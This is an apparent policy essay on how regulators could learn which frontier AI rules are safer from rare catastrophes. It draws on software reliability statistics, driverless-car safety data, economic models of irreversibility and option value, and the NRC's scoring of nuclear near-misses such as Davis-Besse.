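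In Littlewood and Strigini's model, a person who starts with no relevant knowledge and sees software run for t hours without failing should give it an even chance of running for another t hours without failing. By the same reasoning, a regulator who knew only that a rule had been in force for ten years without a catastrophic failure should give even odds that the next ten years will also pass without one. Littlewood and Strigini add that a repair can introduce a new fault, so the hours before the repair don't fully count as evidence about the repaired program. Experimentalist governance faces a similar difficulty whenever it revises a rule, because the years without failure were observed under the old version.

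The one way to shorten the wait is to test inputs faster than the system would receive them in use. If a system takes one input a day and a computer can test an input in a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli's million years shrink to 16 months. Faster computers have since made long simulations practical. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, observe that this leaves doubt about the test itself, since the simulation may be unrealistic or may fail to recognise a wrong answer. The rule of three applies to test runs too, but nobody can speed up a society to test a new law.

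### What driverless cars show now

The best-known version of the calculation concerns driverless cars. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation study by Kalra and Paddock, took the US road death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles as a benchmark. It found that driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate is no higher. This is the rule of three with miles in place of years. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

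To show with 80% power that the cars are 20% safer than people, the same fleet would have to drive 11 billion miles, which would take about 500 years. This is an underestimate, because the calculation treats the human death rate as fixed and exactly known. Kalra and Paddock concluded that regulators should plan from the start to generate new knowledge, review it and revise their rules, which is close to what experimentalists propose. By their figures, however, such a review would have enough data on injuries long before it had enough on deaths.

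That is roughly what has happened with Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities. By the end of June 2026, its cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver. It reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. Its figures imply about 3 such crashes instead of about 58, a difference far too large to be due to chance. Quartz (2026) puts the total at just over 220 million miles in March, so the fleet now adds around 50 million miles every three months.

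Waymo has now driven almost exactly Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but it says it still lacks the mileage for a statistically significant result on deaths alone. At the national rate, human drivers would have caused only about three deaths over that distance. The 275 million miles are enough only if nobody dies, and a single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million.

Waymo produced these figures about its own cars, but an independent study reached a similar conclusion. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from a research institute funded by American insurers, found 68% fewer police-reportable crashes over about 50 million driverless miles. The result varied from 76% fewer in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. IIHS could not calculate rates for Waymo's competitors, because companies must report their crashes but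 not their mileage. Not everyone accepts that driverless cars are safer. Zipper's 2026 article is titled *We Still Don’t Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, and critics cited by Quartz want more studies that don't depend on Waymo.

The safety of driverless cars became measurable because each crash harms few people, the fleet can grow while the evidence comes in, and injuries are much more common than deaths. None of these conditions holds for a frontier AI catastrophe on the scale that the American state laws cover.

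### When the technology changes first

The 4,500-year figure in the example holds only if A and B keep the same rates throughout. Even self-driving cars change much sooner than that. Waymo combines the crashes from all its software versions because separate counts would be too small to analyse, so its total reflects an average of past versions rather than the one on the road today.

Frontier AI companies replace their leading models within months. If a generation of models lasts one year, fifty states divided between A and B would average 0.375 catastrophes per generation, and more than two thirds of generations would have none. To observe 68 catastrophes, an observer would have to combine about 180 generations and assume that a rule works equally well on all of them. Littlewood and Strigini faced the same problem with software, where engineers often argue that a new product is safe because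 similar ones were. They found no accepted measure of how similar two programs are. Even if a development method has succeeded ten times out of ten, a person with no other knowledge should expect it to fail next time with a probability of about 8%.

### When one disaster outweighs the rest

Counting catastrophes ignores their sizes, which can differ enormously. Losses are heavy-tailed when a few extreme events account for much of the total, as with deaths in wars and pandemics. The average of past losses is then a poor guide to future losses, because most records are too short to include the extremes.

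Suppose that under rule A, 999 catastrophes in 1,000 kill 100 people each, and the remaining one kills a million. The true average is about 1,100 deaths per catastrophe. But a record of 68 catastrophes has a 93% chance of containing none of the largest kind, and its average would then be 100, about one-eleventh of the true figure. The errors balance out over many records, because the few that include a million-death catastrophe give averages that are far too high. But a regulator has only one record, which will probably understate the average death toll.

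This can change which of the two rules is better. Suppose B still halves the number of catastrophes, but one in 250 of those that happen under B kills a million people. On average, about 11 people would then die per jurisdiction-year under A and about 20 under B. An observer who waited 4,500 years and recorded all 68 catastrophes would probably choose B, since there is an 87% chance that none of them would be that large. A real rule might have this effect if it prevented many small misuses of AI by concentrating the technology in a few companies, where a single failure could do much more damage.

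### Disasters that leave no record

The most extreme disasters raise a further difficulty, because nobody would be left to record them. People can look back only on a history that allowed them to exist, so the past will seem to contain few events that could have wiped them out. *Anthropic Shadow* (Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, 2010) argues that estimates based on that past, such as how often large asteroids hit the Earth, will be too low, and that the bias is worst for the deadliest events.

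If 1,000 separate worlds followed rule A and 1,000 followed rule B, and every catastrophe killed everyone in its world, about 368 of the A worlds and 607 of the B worlds would remain after a century. Historians in all 975 would find no catastrophes in their records, so those under A could not tell from the records that they had been lucky.

Critics deny that this makes the record misleading. In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, the philosopher Teruji Thomas rejects the comparison with ordinary survivorship bias, such as judging an investment strategy only by the funds still in business. Much depends on whether people may count their own survival as evidence. If they may, a survivor who doesn't know which rule applies should lean towards B, since 607 of the 975 surviving worlds have it. Those odds, 1.65 to 1, are the same as a hundred clean years gave before. If they must take their survival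 for granted, the clean century is no evidence for either rule, because every survivor has one.

For a regulator, then, the dispute is about whether there is weak evidence or none. It concerns only disasters that would leave no observers anywhere, because if a catastrophe devastated one state, people in the other forty-nine would record it.

### What prior knowledge can add

Engineers understand many things well enough to trust them without testing them to destruction. They don't need statistics on collapses to know that a bridge with thicker cables can carry more weight. A regulator can reason about AI in the same way, and may have good grounds to prefer one rule long before the 68th catastrophe.

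One method is to break a catastrophe down into steps that happen often enough to measure. Suppose that criminals make two serious attempts a year to misuse a model, that its safeguards fail one time in 20, and that the authorities then fail to stop the attack one time in 10. Multiplying these three numbers gives rule A's rate of 0.01 catastrophes a year, and each of the three could be estimated from a few years of data. A rule that halved the safeguards' failure rate would halve the risk.

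The multiplication is right only if the steps fail independently. Littlewood and Strigini report experiments in which different teams wrote versions of the same program, in the hope that one would work when another failed. Using several versions improved reliability, but by much less than independence would imply, partly because some inputs are hard for every team. In the example, if the attacks that defeat a model's safeguards are also the hardest for the authorities to stop, so that half of them succeed instead of a tenth, the risk is five times higher. Butler and Finelli argue that testing can't confirm independence at the levels of reliability that matter most, because joint failures are too rare.

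Using prior knowledge also makes the conclusion depend on whose knowledge is used. Suppose one official starts out 90% confident that B halves the risk rather than making no difference, and another starts out only 10% confident. After ten clean years under B, they should be at 90.4% and 10.5%. Both have reasoned correctly, yet they are almost as far apart as before. The doubtful official would need about 880 clean years to reach the other's initial 90%. A company that dislikes a rule and the regulator who wrote it can each choose the starting point that suits them.

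Littlewood and Strigini accept strong prior beliefs only if they have a scientific foundation, and note that software engineers have often made bold claims for their methods with little evidence. In 2011 they still wanted people to put their doubts into numbers, so that others could see which assumptions the argument depends on. Some engineers they respect disagree, and think that putting such numbers on design faults tempts people to deceive themselves. Where the evidence cannot support the safety level a regulator demands, Littlewood and Strigini see two honest options. The authorities can refuse to allow the system, or they can openly set a less demanding target and defend it as a political decision about how much risk to accept.

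## What changes when a failure cannot be undone?

Counting 68 catastrophes makes sense only if society recovers from each one and continues the comparison. If a failure is irreversible, people may learn which rule was wrong too late to apply the lesson. Writers on technology worried about this long before frontier AI existed, mostly because of nuclear power.

### When trial and error is safe

In *No Moral Nukes* (1980), the philosopher Robert Goodin set two conditions for learning by trial and error. People must have good reason to expect that errors will be small, since otherwise the harm outweighs the value of the lessons. They must also be able to recognise errors immediately and correct them. Goodin argued that nuclear power meets neither condition. The physics that makes a small accident possible also makes a large one possible, and a leaking waste store may harm people so slowly that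 the evidence comes too late to change the policy.

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a dilemma. While a technology is young, people can easily change it but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on it that changing it is slow and expensive. He doubted that better forecasts would solve this, and wanted governments to favour choices whose mistakes they could discover quickly and correct cheaply.

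A technology can become hard to correct even without an accident. *Is Nuclear Returning Too Fast or Too Slow?*, in The New Atlantis, warns that large nuclear plants take so long to build, and tie up so much money, that their builders get few attempts and learn little from each. Wind turbines started small and grew gradually, which gave designers many cheap attempts. *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans, 2024) gives an older example. Reactors cooled with heavy water were at first cheaper to run than those using ordinary water, and probably safer. But the builders of nuclear submarines chose ordinary water, private companies followed, and the other designs fell behind.

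In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom applied this reasoning to the extreme case of risks that threaten to wipe out intelligent life that originated on Earth, or to reduce its potential permanently and drastically. He argued that trial and error can't work against such risks because nobody would be left in a position to learn, so humanity would have to foresee them and act in advance.

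Bostrom's claim is nearly true by definition, and therefore narrow. It doesn't cover a cyberattack that kills 60 people, which California's SB 53 would count as catastrophic. The deaths would be irreversible, but the state could still change its law to protect everyone else. Learning from a failure depends less on whether some of the harm is permanent, as it nearly always is, than on whether anyone will be able to make the next decision.

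### The dangers of doing nothing

In *Trial Without Error* (1979), the American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued that people who demand a guarantee against errors make the world more dangerous. He wrote it as a letter to the editor of *American Scientist*, days after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Pioneers pay for unreliable first models, he wrote, and later users benefit from the faults the pioneers find. With fewer trials there are fewer mistakes to learn from, so more faults go uncorrected. Choosing to do nothing new also has risks, he argued, and a society that spends heavily on guarding against every danger it can imagine will have less left to deal with an unexpected one.

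He contrasted anticipation, or preventing harm in advance, with resilience, the ability to overcome difficulties after they occur. A resilient society would guard against only the most likely or most dangerous harms and rely on variety to cope with the rest. He did not want to ban nuclear power, but said he would want to limit it if it came to dominate the energy industry.

Wildavsky's 1988 book *Searching for Safety* extended the argument to how plants, animals and the human body deal with danger. He agreed that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm, but held that resilience is usually the better strategy. Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) had conceded more in *The Prophylactic Presidency*, where they accepted that people would need to anticipate the difficulties from which they could not recover if their situation seemed so precarious that the slightest error could spread and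 cause a catastrophe.

That concession brings Wildavsky close to Bostrom. Resilience requires survivors with enough resources to respond. In his letter, Wildavsky compared people who refuse all risk to film gangsters who warn that "your first mistake will be your last". He meant this as a parody, but the warning is literally true of an existential risk. His approach also works best when small errors come before large ones, which may not happen with AI. But almost any new technology could conceivably lead to disaster, and he was right that proving the absence of harm is extremely expensive. Bostrom's argument applies only where there is some reason to take the irreversible outcome seriously.

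Delay can do irreversible harm too. Suppose a new AI system would speed up medical research enough to save 10,000 lives a year. A one-year pause would then lead to 10,000 deaths that the system would have prevented. If the feared catastrophe would kill 10 million people, the pause saves lives on average only if it lowers the chance of that catastrophe by more than 0.1 percentage points. Nobody could confirm such a small reduction by counting past disasters, so supporters and opponents of the pause both have to rely on judgement.

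### What waiting is worth

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher asked when a government should develop a natural area. A government that preserves the area can still develop it later, but it can't undo development. If it expects to learn more about the area's value, it therefore has an extra reason to wait, even if it isn't averse to risk. Claude Henry independently reached a similar result the same year. The extra benefit of waiting is option value. In Listokin's search model, option value was the reason to try the uncertain policy B, but it favours waiting when the step is irreversible.

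Listokin illustrates the reversal by changing his example. Policy A still yields $50 a year, and B still costs $20 to introduce. B now has a 60% chance of yielding $120 a year and a 40% chance of yielding nothing, so its average of $72 is better than A's $50. But a regulator who adopts B can never return to A. At the same 10 percent discount rate, $120 a year for ever is worth $1,200 today, and adopting B at once is worth:

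−20 + 0.6 × 1,200 + 0.4 × 0 = $700

Now suppose that the regulator keeps A for a year, and that during this year the truth about B comes out anyway. The regulator then adopts B if it works and keeps A if it doesn't:

50 + 0.6 × (−20 + 1,090.91) + 0.4 × 454.55 = $874.36

With uniform discounting, the total is about $871 and the conclusion is the same. If B were reversible, trying it immediately and going back to A after a failed year would be worth about $882, slightly more than waiting, so irreversibility alone is enough to change the choice.

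Waiting is better here only because the regulator can learn the truth without anyone adopting B. If it learns nothing during the year, it faces the same choice as before, and the delay has reduced the total to about $682. Still, even a 10% chance of learning the truth during the year makes waiting slightly better than acting at once. If the regulator is certain to learn the truth eventually, waiting is better even if that takes seven years, but not if it takes eight.

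For a government deciding on frontier AI, much therefore depends on how it would learn the truth. It might learn from research, or by waiting while another jurisdiction goes first, which is what supporters of regulatory variation hope for. But waiting does not avoid the risk of the trial if a catastrophe elsewhere would reach the jurisdiction that waited.

Many rules are neither permanent nor easy to change. Listokin finds that if both A and B must stay in place for at least four years, adopting B at once is worth $836.60 and starting with A is worth $774.87. Keeping A is then also a commitment, so the cautious choice loses its advantage. He notes that agencies can usually change a rule more easily than legislatures can change a statute, and he recommends sunset clauses, under which a law lapses on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it. But a sunset clause makes only the law reversible.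 If a permissive law lets a company publish a dangerous model's weights, people who downloaded them will still have them after the law lapses.

Regulators who want to use this reasoning may also have to convince a court. Spitzer and Talley (2014) write in *On Experimentation and Real Options in Financial Regulation* that American judges have arguably discouraged financial agencies from counting what they would learn from a provisional rule as one of its benefits. Spitzer and Talley find no principled basis for excluding that learning. But their model also suggests that regulators may be too eager to experiment in the field, while judges are too reluctant to let them.

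### Irreversible, or just very large?

Listokin concludes from his examples that irreversible harm justifies precaution but catastrophic harm alone does not. If a disaster is painful but short, the regulator can drop the failed policy and use what it learned. The size of the loss matters only because it lowers the policy's average value.

He takes the distinction from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), but Sunstein wanted special precautions against both kinds of harm. He thought regulators should pay to keep the option of preventing a harm later when it is irreversible and poorly understood. He gave other reasons for precautions against catastrophes, including that people sometimes give too little weight to a small chance of an enormous loss, and that politicians put off precautions when they would have to pay now for benefits in the distant future.

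The size of a loss matters more than Listokin's conclusion suggests. In a modified version of his example, B is reversible, only a trial can reveal whether it works, and a failure also causes a single large loss in the first year, after which everything returns to normal. Trying B is better than keeping A for good as long as that loss is below $1,050, which equals 21 years of A's benefits. Above that, the regulator should not try B, even though every effect of a failure would be over within a year.

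Listokin would probably accept this sum, since he notes that a lasting harm is mathematically equivalent to a large loss at the start. But if so, a large enough temporary loss can rule out an experiment just as a permanent one can. When a catastrophe kills many people, the harm is both very large and permanent.

### Learning by waiting or by using

Economists who have applied this reasoning to AI reach different advice, largely because they make different assumptions about how people learn.

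Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy with many sectors, each of which can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may lead to a disaster. If it does, each sector that uses it suffers damage in proportion to the technology's capabilities, and some sectors can't switch back. Each year without a disaster makes people more confident that none is coming. If μ is the probability that a disaster is coming, and λ is the yearly rate at which it would then arrive, μ changes over time by:

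dμ/dt = −λ × μ × (1 − μ)

For example, suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a disaster is coming, and expects it to take ten years on average to arrive if so. After ten years without a disaster, they should lower that chance to about 27%, and after twenty, to about 12%.

Acemoglu and Lensman conclude that sectors where a disaster would do the least damage should adopt the technology first. Under reasonable conditions, adoption should start slowly and speed up only once people are fairly sure that no disaster is coming. They also find that, at least after an initial period, a technology that improves faster should spread more slowly, because a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong and a short delay gives up little when the benefits will keep growing for a long time. Companies will tend to adopt too fast because they bear only part of the damage. A tax set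 separately for each sector could correct this. If that isn't feasible, a temporary ban in the most dangerous sectors may help.

Their decisive assumption is that the number of sectors using the technology doesn't affect how fast people learn. They assume this mostly for simplicity, but consider it reasonable because people can gradually recognise many misuses before a technology spreads everywhere.

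In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) makes the opposite assumption, that people discover harm only through use. In his two-period model, if AI is harmful, the chance of finding out in the first period equals the share of possible uses that society has adopted. He compares this with "lab learning", where research can reveal the harm without any adoption.

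Suppose full adoption brings a benefit of 1 in each period, harmful AI does damage of 4, the second period counts 90% as much as the first, and research has a 50% chance of discovering harm if it exists. Gans's model then gives the best level of adoption in the first period for an optimistic planner, who thinks there is a 20% chance that AI is harmful, and for a pessimistic one, who puts the chance at 27%.

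| How the planner learns | Can adoption be reversed? | Optimist (20%) | Pessimist (27%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | Yes or no | Full | None |
| Through use | Yes | Full | Full |
| Through use | No | About 69% | About 45% |
| Through research | Yes | Full | None |
| Through research | No | None | None |

Irreversibility makes the optimist slow down in both cases. But if use is the only way to learn, the pessimist should adopt more AI than someone who expects to learn nothing, because otherwise they may never discover that AI is safe. Gans suspects that laboratories will miss harms that depend on how people change their behaviour. For example, generative AI may discourage students at first but later give them new ways to learn.

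The argument for learning through use depends on the planner still being there in the second period. Horner and Skrzypacz explain that in a "bad news" model, people grow more confident as time passes without bad news, so once they have good enough reason to start a risky activity, they should continue until bad news arrives. This is sensible if the bad news is a warning or a tolerable loss. But if the only possible news is a catastrophe that leaves nobody able to make a second decision, using the technology teaches nothing that anyone can act on, and learning is no longer a reason to adopt it.

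In his work on the direction of innovation, Gans also finds that holding companies liable for harm afterwards often works better than restricting a technology in advance, because liability makes them weigh possible harm while still letting society learn. This conclusion has a similar limit. A company can't pay more in damages than it owns, so liability gives it little reason to distinguish between a disaster that would bankrupt it and one a hundred times worse.

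### Catastrophes already under way

A catastrophe can become unavoidable long before anyone notices. Warming may already have passed the point at which the Greenland ice sheet will melt, and this might not be visible in the melting for decades. *Catastrophes, delays, and learning* (Liski and Salanié, 2026) models this delay. A planner controls a quantity such as the temperature or the number of infected people. If that quantity passes an unknown threshold, a catastrophe will follow after an unpredictable delay. The planner sees only the catastrophe, not when the threshold was crossed.

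Liski and Salanié call the probability that past actions have already triggered a catastrophe the "legacy of the past". Suppose a step had a 10% chance of triggering a catastrophe that would take ten years on average to appear. If no catastrophe appears, the legacy falls to about 8% after two years and about 4% after ten. A clean record is therefore weaker evidence that no catastrophe has been triggered when the risky steps are recent, as nearly all of them are in frontier AI.

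A large legacy can be a reason for either more caution or less. Liski and Salanié compare two targets. The first is the level at which a planner would stop if they learned the result of every step instantly. The second is the level a planner would aim for if a catastrophe were certain to come. If the second target is higher, holding back does little to reduce the damage, so a planner with a large legacy should take more risk and enjoy the benefits while they last, which Liski and Salanié call fatalism.

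If the second target is lower, holding back reduces the damage, and a planner with a large enough legacy should cut back sharply. As time passes and nothing happens, the legacy shrinks and the planner can cautiously start again. In a pandemic, this could mean an early lockdown followed by a reopening that eventually allows as many infections as before, or more. So experiments can stop and later resume even if no one has changed their preferences or made a mistake.

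For AI, the choice between fatalism and caution would depend on what restraint can still achieve after the trigger. If criminals have already copied a dangerous model, stopping its developer from selling it may do little to reduce the damage. But slowing adoption would help if the danger is a hidden flaw in a model that hospitals and power companies are adopting, because fewer of them would fail together.

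### Asking someone who knows

Computer scientists face a similar problem with programs that learn by acting. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, point out that most learning methods with proven guarantees rely on trying every possible behaviour, which makes sense only if the program can recover from any mistake. In their example, a program must choose between two actions, one leading to high reward for ever and the other to low reward for ever. Without other information, the program can't find out which is which until it has committed itself, so no method can guarantee a good result.

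Plaut and colleagues give the program a mentor who can show it what to do. The program asks for help in unfamiliar situations and applies the answers to similar ones later. They prove that, over a long enough time, the program's average performance approaches the mentor's while the share of steps on which it asks for help falls towards zero. The proof assumes that what works in one situation is a reasonable guide to similar situations.

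The guarantee weakens quickly as situations become more complicated. If situations can differ in ten independent ways, halving the proof's upper limit on the average shortfall takes about four million times as many steps, although a program may do better in practice. For governments, the greater difficulty is finding a mentor. A country building its first nuclear plant can ask one that has run them for decades, but nobody has that kind of experience with frontier AI catastrophes.

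### When one failure ends the trial for everyone

Suppose that ten jurisdictions live under rule A from the running example, with a 1% chance of catastrophe in each every year. The chance of at least one catastrophe in ten years is:

1 − 0.99^100 = 63%

Under rule B, which has a 0.5% yearly chance of catastrophic failure, the cumulative risk is 39%. If the harm stays where it happens, the other nine jurisdictions can learn from a failure in the tenth. If it spreads to all of them, each jurisdiction's safety depends at least as much on the others' rules as on its own. If one jurisdiction switches to B while the other nine keep A, the shared risk falls only from 63% to 62%.

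Harm that spreads across jurisdictions also weakens each one's incentive to be careful. Suppose a lax rule earns one of ten jurisdictions $1 billion a year but adds half a percentage point to the yearly chance of a catastrophe that would cost $1 trillion, spread equally over all ten. The added risk costs an average of $5 billion a year, of which the jurisdiction bears only $0.5 billion. It gains a net $0.5 billion while the others together lose $4.5 billion. If all ten adopt the lax rule, each gains $1 billion a year and loses about $5 billion.

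Regulators would learn very little from one catastrophe about which rule is safer. Suppose that five jurisdictions adopt rule A, five adopt rule B, and the first catastrophe ends the trial for everyone. One official thinks A is twice as risky as B, and another thinks B is twice as risky as A. The first official therefore gives a two-thirds chance that the catastrophe will happen under A, and the second gives a one-third chance. If it does happen under A, the evidence favours the first official's view by a factor of only two. Someone who thought the two views equally likely should now give the first a 67% chance of being right. The quiet years before the catastrophe add nothing, because both officials expected the same total number of failures across the ten jurisdictions.

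Trying both rules doesn't make the jurisdictions safer in the meantime, either. If nobody knows which rule is better and all ten jurisdictions adopt one chosen by a coin toss, their chance of a catastrophe within ten years is 51%. With five under each rule, it is 53%.

This weakens Listokin's case against preemption, which is that a uniform rule would destroy the information we could get from comparing different rules. That information has almost no value if it arrives only with a catastrophe that ends the trial. His argument is still strong if we can learn which rule is safer from other evidence.

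### When one rule fails everywhere

Uniform rules can also be dangerous. Roberta Romano, a law professor at Yale, made this case about the Basel accords, in which financial regulators agree on how much capital banks must hold, in *For Diversity in the International Regulation of Financial Institutions* (2014). Common rules encourage banks around the world to adopt similar strategies, so a mistake in the rules can get many of them into trouble at once. Romano argued that this had contributed to the global financial crisis. She proposed letting countries depart from the accords, subject to review by the other members, which is close to what experimentalists recommend. In 1979, Wildavsky expressed a similar fear about large organisations. He thought the uniform response they promote would probably be "as wrong as it is late", and that by then other ways to respond would have disappeared.

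Whether variety in rules makes the world safer depends on how many failures the world can survive. Suppose each rule has a 10% chance of containing a hidden flaw that eventually causes a disaster in every jurisdiction using it. If ten jurisdictions share one rule, there is a 10% chance that all ten fail and a 90% chance that none does. If they use ten different rules with unrelated flaws, the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion, but the chance that at least one fails is 65%. The average number of failures is one in both cases. A world that can survive one failure but not ten is far safer with different rules. If a single failure would ruin everyone, different rules raise the risk of ruin from 10% to 65%.

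Romano's argument therefore fits banking better than the worst AI risks. A country whose banks fail can borrow from countries with working banks, but an engineered pandemic would spread beyond the country whose AI rule had failed. Her argument still matters for AI disasters that leave other jurisdictions able to help. It would also matter if a single international standard overlooked a danger, because every regulator who relied on that standard would miss it too.

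The risk also depends on how different rules combine. Suppose two jurisdictions each test a dangerous model, and each test independently misses the danger one time in ten. If the developer has to pass both tests before releasing the model anywhere, the model gets through one time in a hundred. If passing either test is enough, and the harm spreads from wherever the model is released, the model gets through 19 times in a hundred.

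## When can a near-miss stand in for a disaster?

If the first catastrophe may end the comparison between rules, regulators need events that happen earlier and more often. Near-misses are an obvious candidate, because a rule's catastrophe rate is the product of two numbers:

catastrophes per year = near-misses per year × conditional probability of catastrophe

The conditional probability of catastrophe is the chance that a given near-miss would have become a catastrophe. Suppose rule A produces 10 near-misses per jurisdiction-year, rule B produces 5, and one near-miss in 1,000 becomes a catastrophe under either rule. Multiplying each near-miss rate by that probability gives the rates in the running example, 0.01 catastrophes per jurisdiction-year under A and 0.005 under B.

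As in the earlier calculation, an observer needs about 68 events to tell the rules apart. But one year under each rule now yields 15 near-misses, so collecting 68 takes about 4.5 years instead of 4,500. With 25 states under each rule, it takes just over two months.

The observer doesn't have to know the conditional probability to compare the rules. As long as it is the same under both, B is twice as safe as A, whether the probability is 1 in 100 or 1 in a million. The probability does matter for deciding whether either rule is safe enough, because ten near-misses a year would mean a catastrophe every ten years on average at 1 in 100, and every 100,000 years at 1 in a million.

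### How the count can mislead

The probability that a near-miss becomes a catastrophe may well differ between two rules. Suppose that six of rule A's ten yearly near-misses are minor slips that could never become catastrophic, and that each of the other four has a 1 in 400 chance of doing so. Rule B prevents five of the slips and none of the serious events. Near-misses fall by half, but the catastrophe rate stays at 0.01 a year. A government that set companies a target for the number of near-misses would encourage them to prevent slips rather than serious events, because slips are usually the easiest to prevent.

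B could be the more dangerous rule. Suppose its near-misses are three times as likely to turn catastrophic, perhaps because companies came to rely on one required safeguard and dropped the others. There would then be 5 × 0.003 = 0.015 catastrophes a year under B, against 0.010 under A, but anyone who counted only near-misses would choose B. Detecting that threefold difference by counting catastrophes would take about 25 of them in total, or 1,000 years under each rule.

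Regulators also see only the near-misses that someone reports. Suppose the conditional probability is again the same under both rules, but companies under A report 30% of their near-misses and companies under B report 80%. The regulator receives 3 reports a year under A and 4 under B, so B looks worse even though it is safer. This could easily happen, because a rule that protects people who report mistakes will attract more reports than one that punishes them.

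More data makes this error more convincing. With 25 states under each rule, the regulator would have about 380 reports after a little over two years. With that many reports, a standard statistical test would have an 80% chance of finding a significant difference in favour of the wrong rule.

A regulator who knew what share of near-misses each group reports could divide the group's number of reports by that share to estimate its total. Three reports at a 30% reporting rate would mean about 10 near-misses, and four at 80% would mean about 5. To estimate the share, inspectors could look for near-misses themselves and check how many the company had reported. But if they found ten and the company had reported three of them, the true share could plausibly be anything from 7% to 65%. Inspectors would also overestimate the share if the near-misses they find most easily are the ones companies tend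 to report.

### Scoring near-misses at nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission estimates a separate conditional probability for each serious event instead of treating all near-misses alike. Its *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) traces the practice to a committee that recommended in 1978 making more use of operating experience. An inquiry into the 1979 Three Mile Island accident made a similar recommendation.

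The programme treats damage to the reactor's core as the disaster to predict. Core damage is itself an imperfect stand-in for harm to the public, since the accident at Three Mile Island melted part of the core but released little radiation.

Plants must report certain events to the NRC. Idaho National Laboratory, a contractor, reviews 100 to 200 reports a year and screens out about 85% of them. An NRC analyst examines the rest, often with a computer model of the plant that contains many event trees. An event tree starts with something going wrong, such as a broken pipe, and branches at each safety system, depending on whether the system works. The analyst multiplies the probabilities along each path that ends in core damage, then adds the results.

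If the plant has suffered a disturbance, such as losing its outside power supply, the analyst treats that event as certain and calculates the chance of core damage from there. If equipment was only out of order, the analyst calculates how much this raised the chance of core damage while it lasted. NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* sets the threshold for a precursor at a probability of 1 in a million. An "important" precursor has a probability of at least 1 in 10,000, and a "significant" one at least 1 in 1,000.

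In February 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered a significant precursor. Water leaking through a cracked nozzle had corroded a cavity in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Over about 16.5 square inches, only a stainless steel lining still held back the reactor's cooling water. The nozzle had probably been leaking for six to eight years.

The plant's owner later found two more faults. After a break, emergency pumps would have drawn water from a sump at the bottom of the building, but loose paint and debris could have blocked the sump's screen. Debris in the water could also have damaged the high-pressure pumps. All three faults had existed together for at least a year, so NRC's *Final Precursor Analysis* (2005) scored them together.

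The most likely path to core damage began with a large break in the lid, to which the analysts gave a 3% chance during the year before the discovery. The sump then had a 20% chance of failing, and the operators had an 80% chance of being unable to recover from that:

0.03 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.0048

The NRC's model puts this path at 4.4 in 1,000, because it uses a slightly lower rate for the break. With all the other paths included, the three faults raised the chance of core damage that year by about 6 in 1,000, roughly 100 times the plant's normal yearly risk.

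Davis-Besse in 2002 is the latest entry on the NRC's list of significant precursors. The plant also appeared on it in 1985, with a score of 1 in 100, after losing the water supply to its steam generators. NRC (2026) found that no event at a commercial plant in fiscal year 2025 was serious enough for its report to Congress on abnormal occurrences, which would include any significant precursor.

### Where the probabilities come from

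Nobody had measured the cavity at Davis-Besse a year before workers found it, so researchers asked experts how big it might have been then and how long the flaw had been growing. To estimate the 3% chance of a large break, they combined the answers with estimated corrosion rates, simulated many possible histories of the lid, and counted those in which it burst. The NRC acknowledges that the experts' judgement limits the quality of the result.

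The 20% chance of sump failure after a large break at Davis-Besse is a middle value between estimates of 10% and 40%. Those estimates drew on an earlier study in which experts rated the chance of blockage from 0.001 (almost impossible) to 0.999 (almost certain). In 1975 a major safety study had put the chance that debris would plug a sump at one in a million, with little explanation, and the NRC's plant models later used 1 in 20,000. The 20% figure is 4,000 times the one in those models, partly because of the debris at Davis-Besse and partly because newer research suggested that the old figures were too low.

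The NRC's analysts changed their assumptions one at a time rather than calculating a margin of error, and got results from about 2 to 30 in 1,000 for the three faults together. Even the lowest result is above the threshold for a significant precursor, so the analysis is good evidence that Davis-Besse was in serious danger. But an uncertainty that large could easily hide a difference like the one between rules A and B.

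Some of these errors would cancel out in a comparison because they would affect plants under both rules equally, but others would not. Most of the NRC's plant models leave out fires and floods inside the plant, which analysts have to consider separately and more roughly. If rule B improved fire safety, much of the benefit might not show up in the scores. The NRC also warned plant owners in a letter that earlier scores might be too high because the models left out some backup equipment. Requiring such equipment would not lower the scores until someone updated the models.

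The number of precursors can also be a misleading guide to the total risk. According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025), there were 10 precursors in 2024 and 74 from 2015 to 2024, the lowest total for any ten-year period since the programme began. But two of the 74, both losses of outside power, account for about 65% of their combined risk.

If half the plants had been under rule A and half under rule B, there would have been a 50% chance that both of these events fell under the same rule by luck. The comparison would then depend mostly on that luck. Adding up the scores is better than counting precursors because it gives more weight to the more dangerous ones, but the total may depend on so few events that it is weak evidence of which rule is safer.

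The NRC takes the lack of any significant upward trend in precursors as a sign that its oversight and the plants' own efforts are working. This is reasonable for precursors in general, though emergency diesel generators have failed more often in recent years. The lack of a trend is much weaker evidence about the most dangerous events. If the true rate of important precursors had doubled from two to four a decade, there would still be a 24% chance of seeing two or fewer in ten years.

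### Do small accidents predict large ones?

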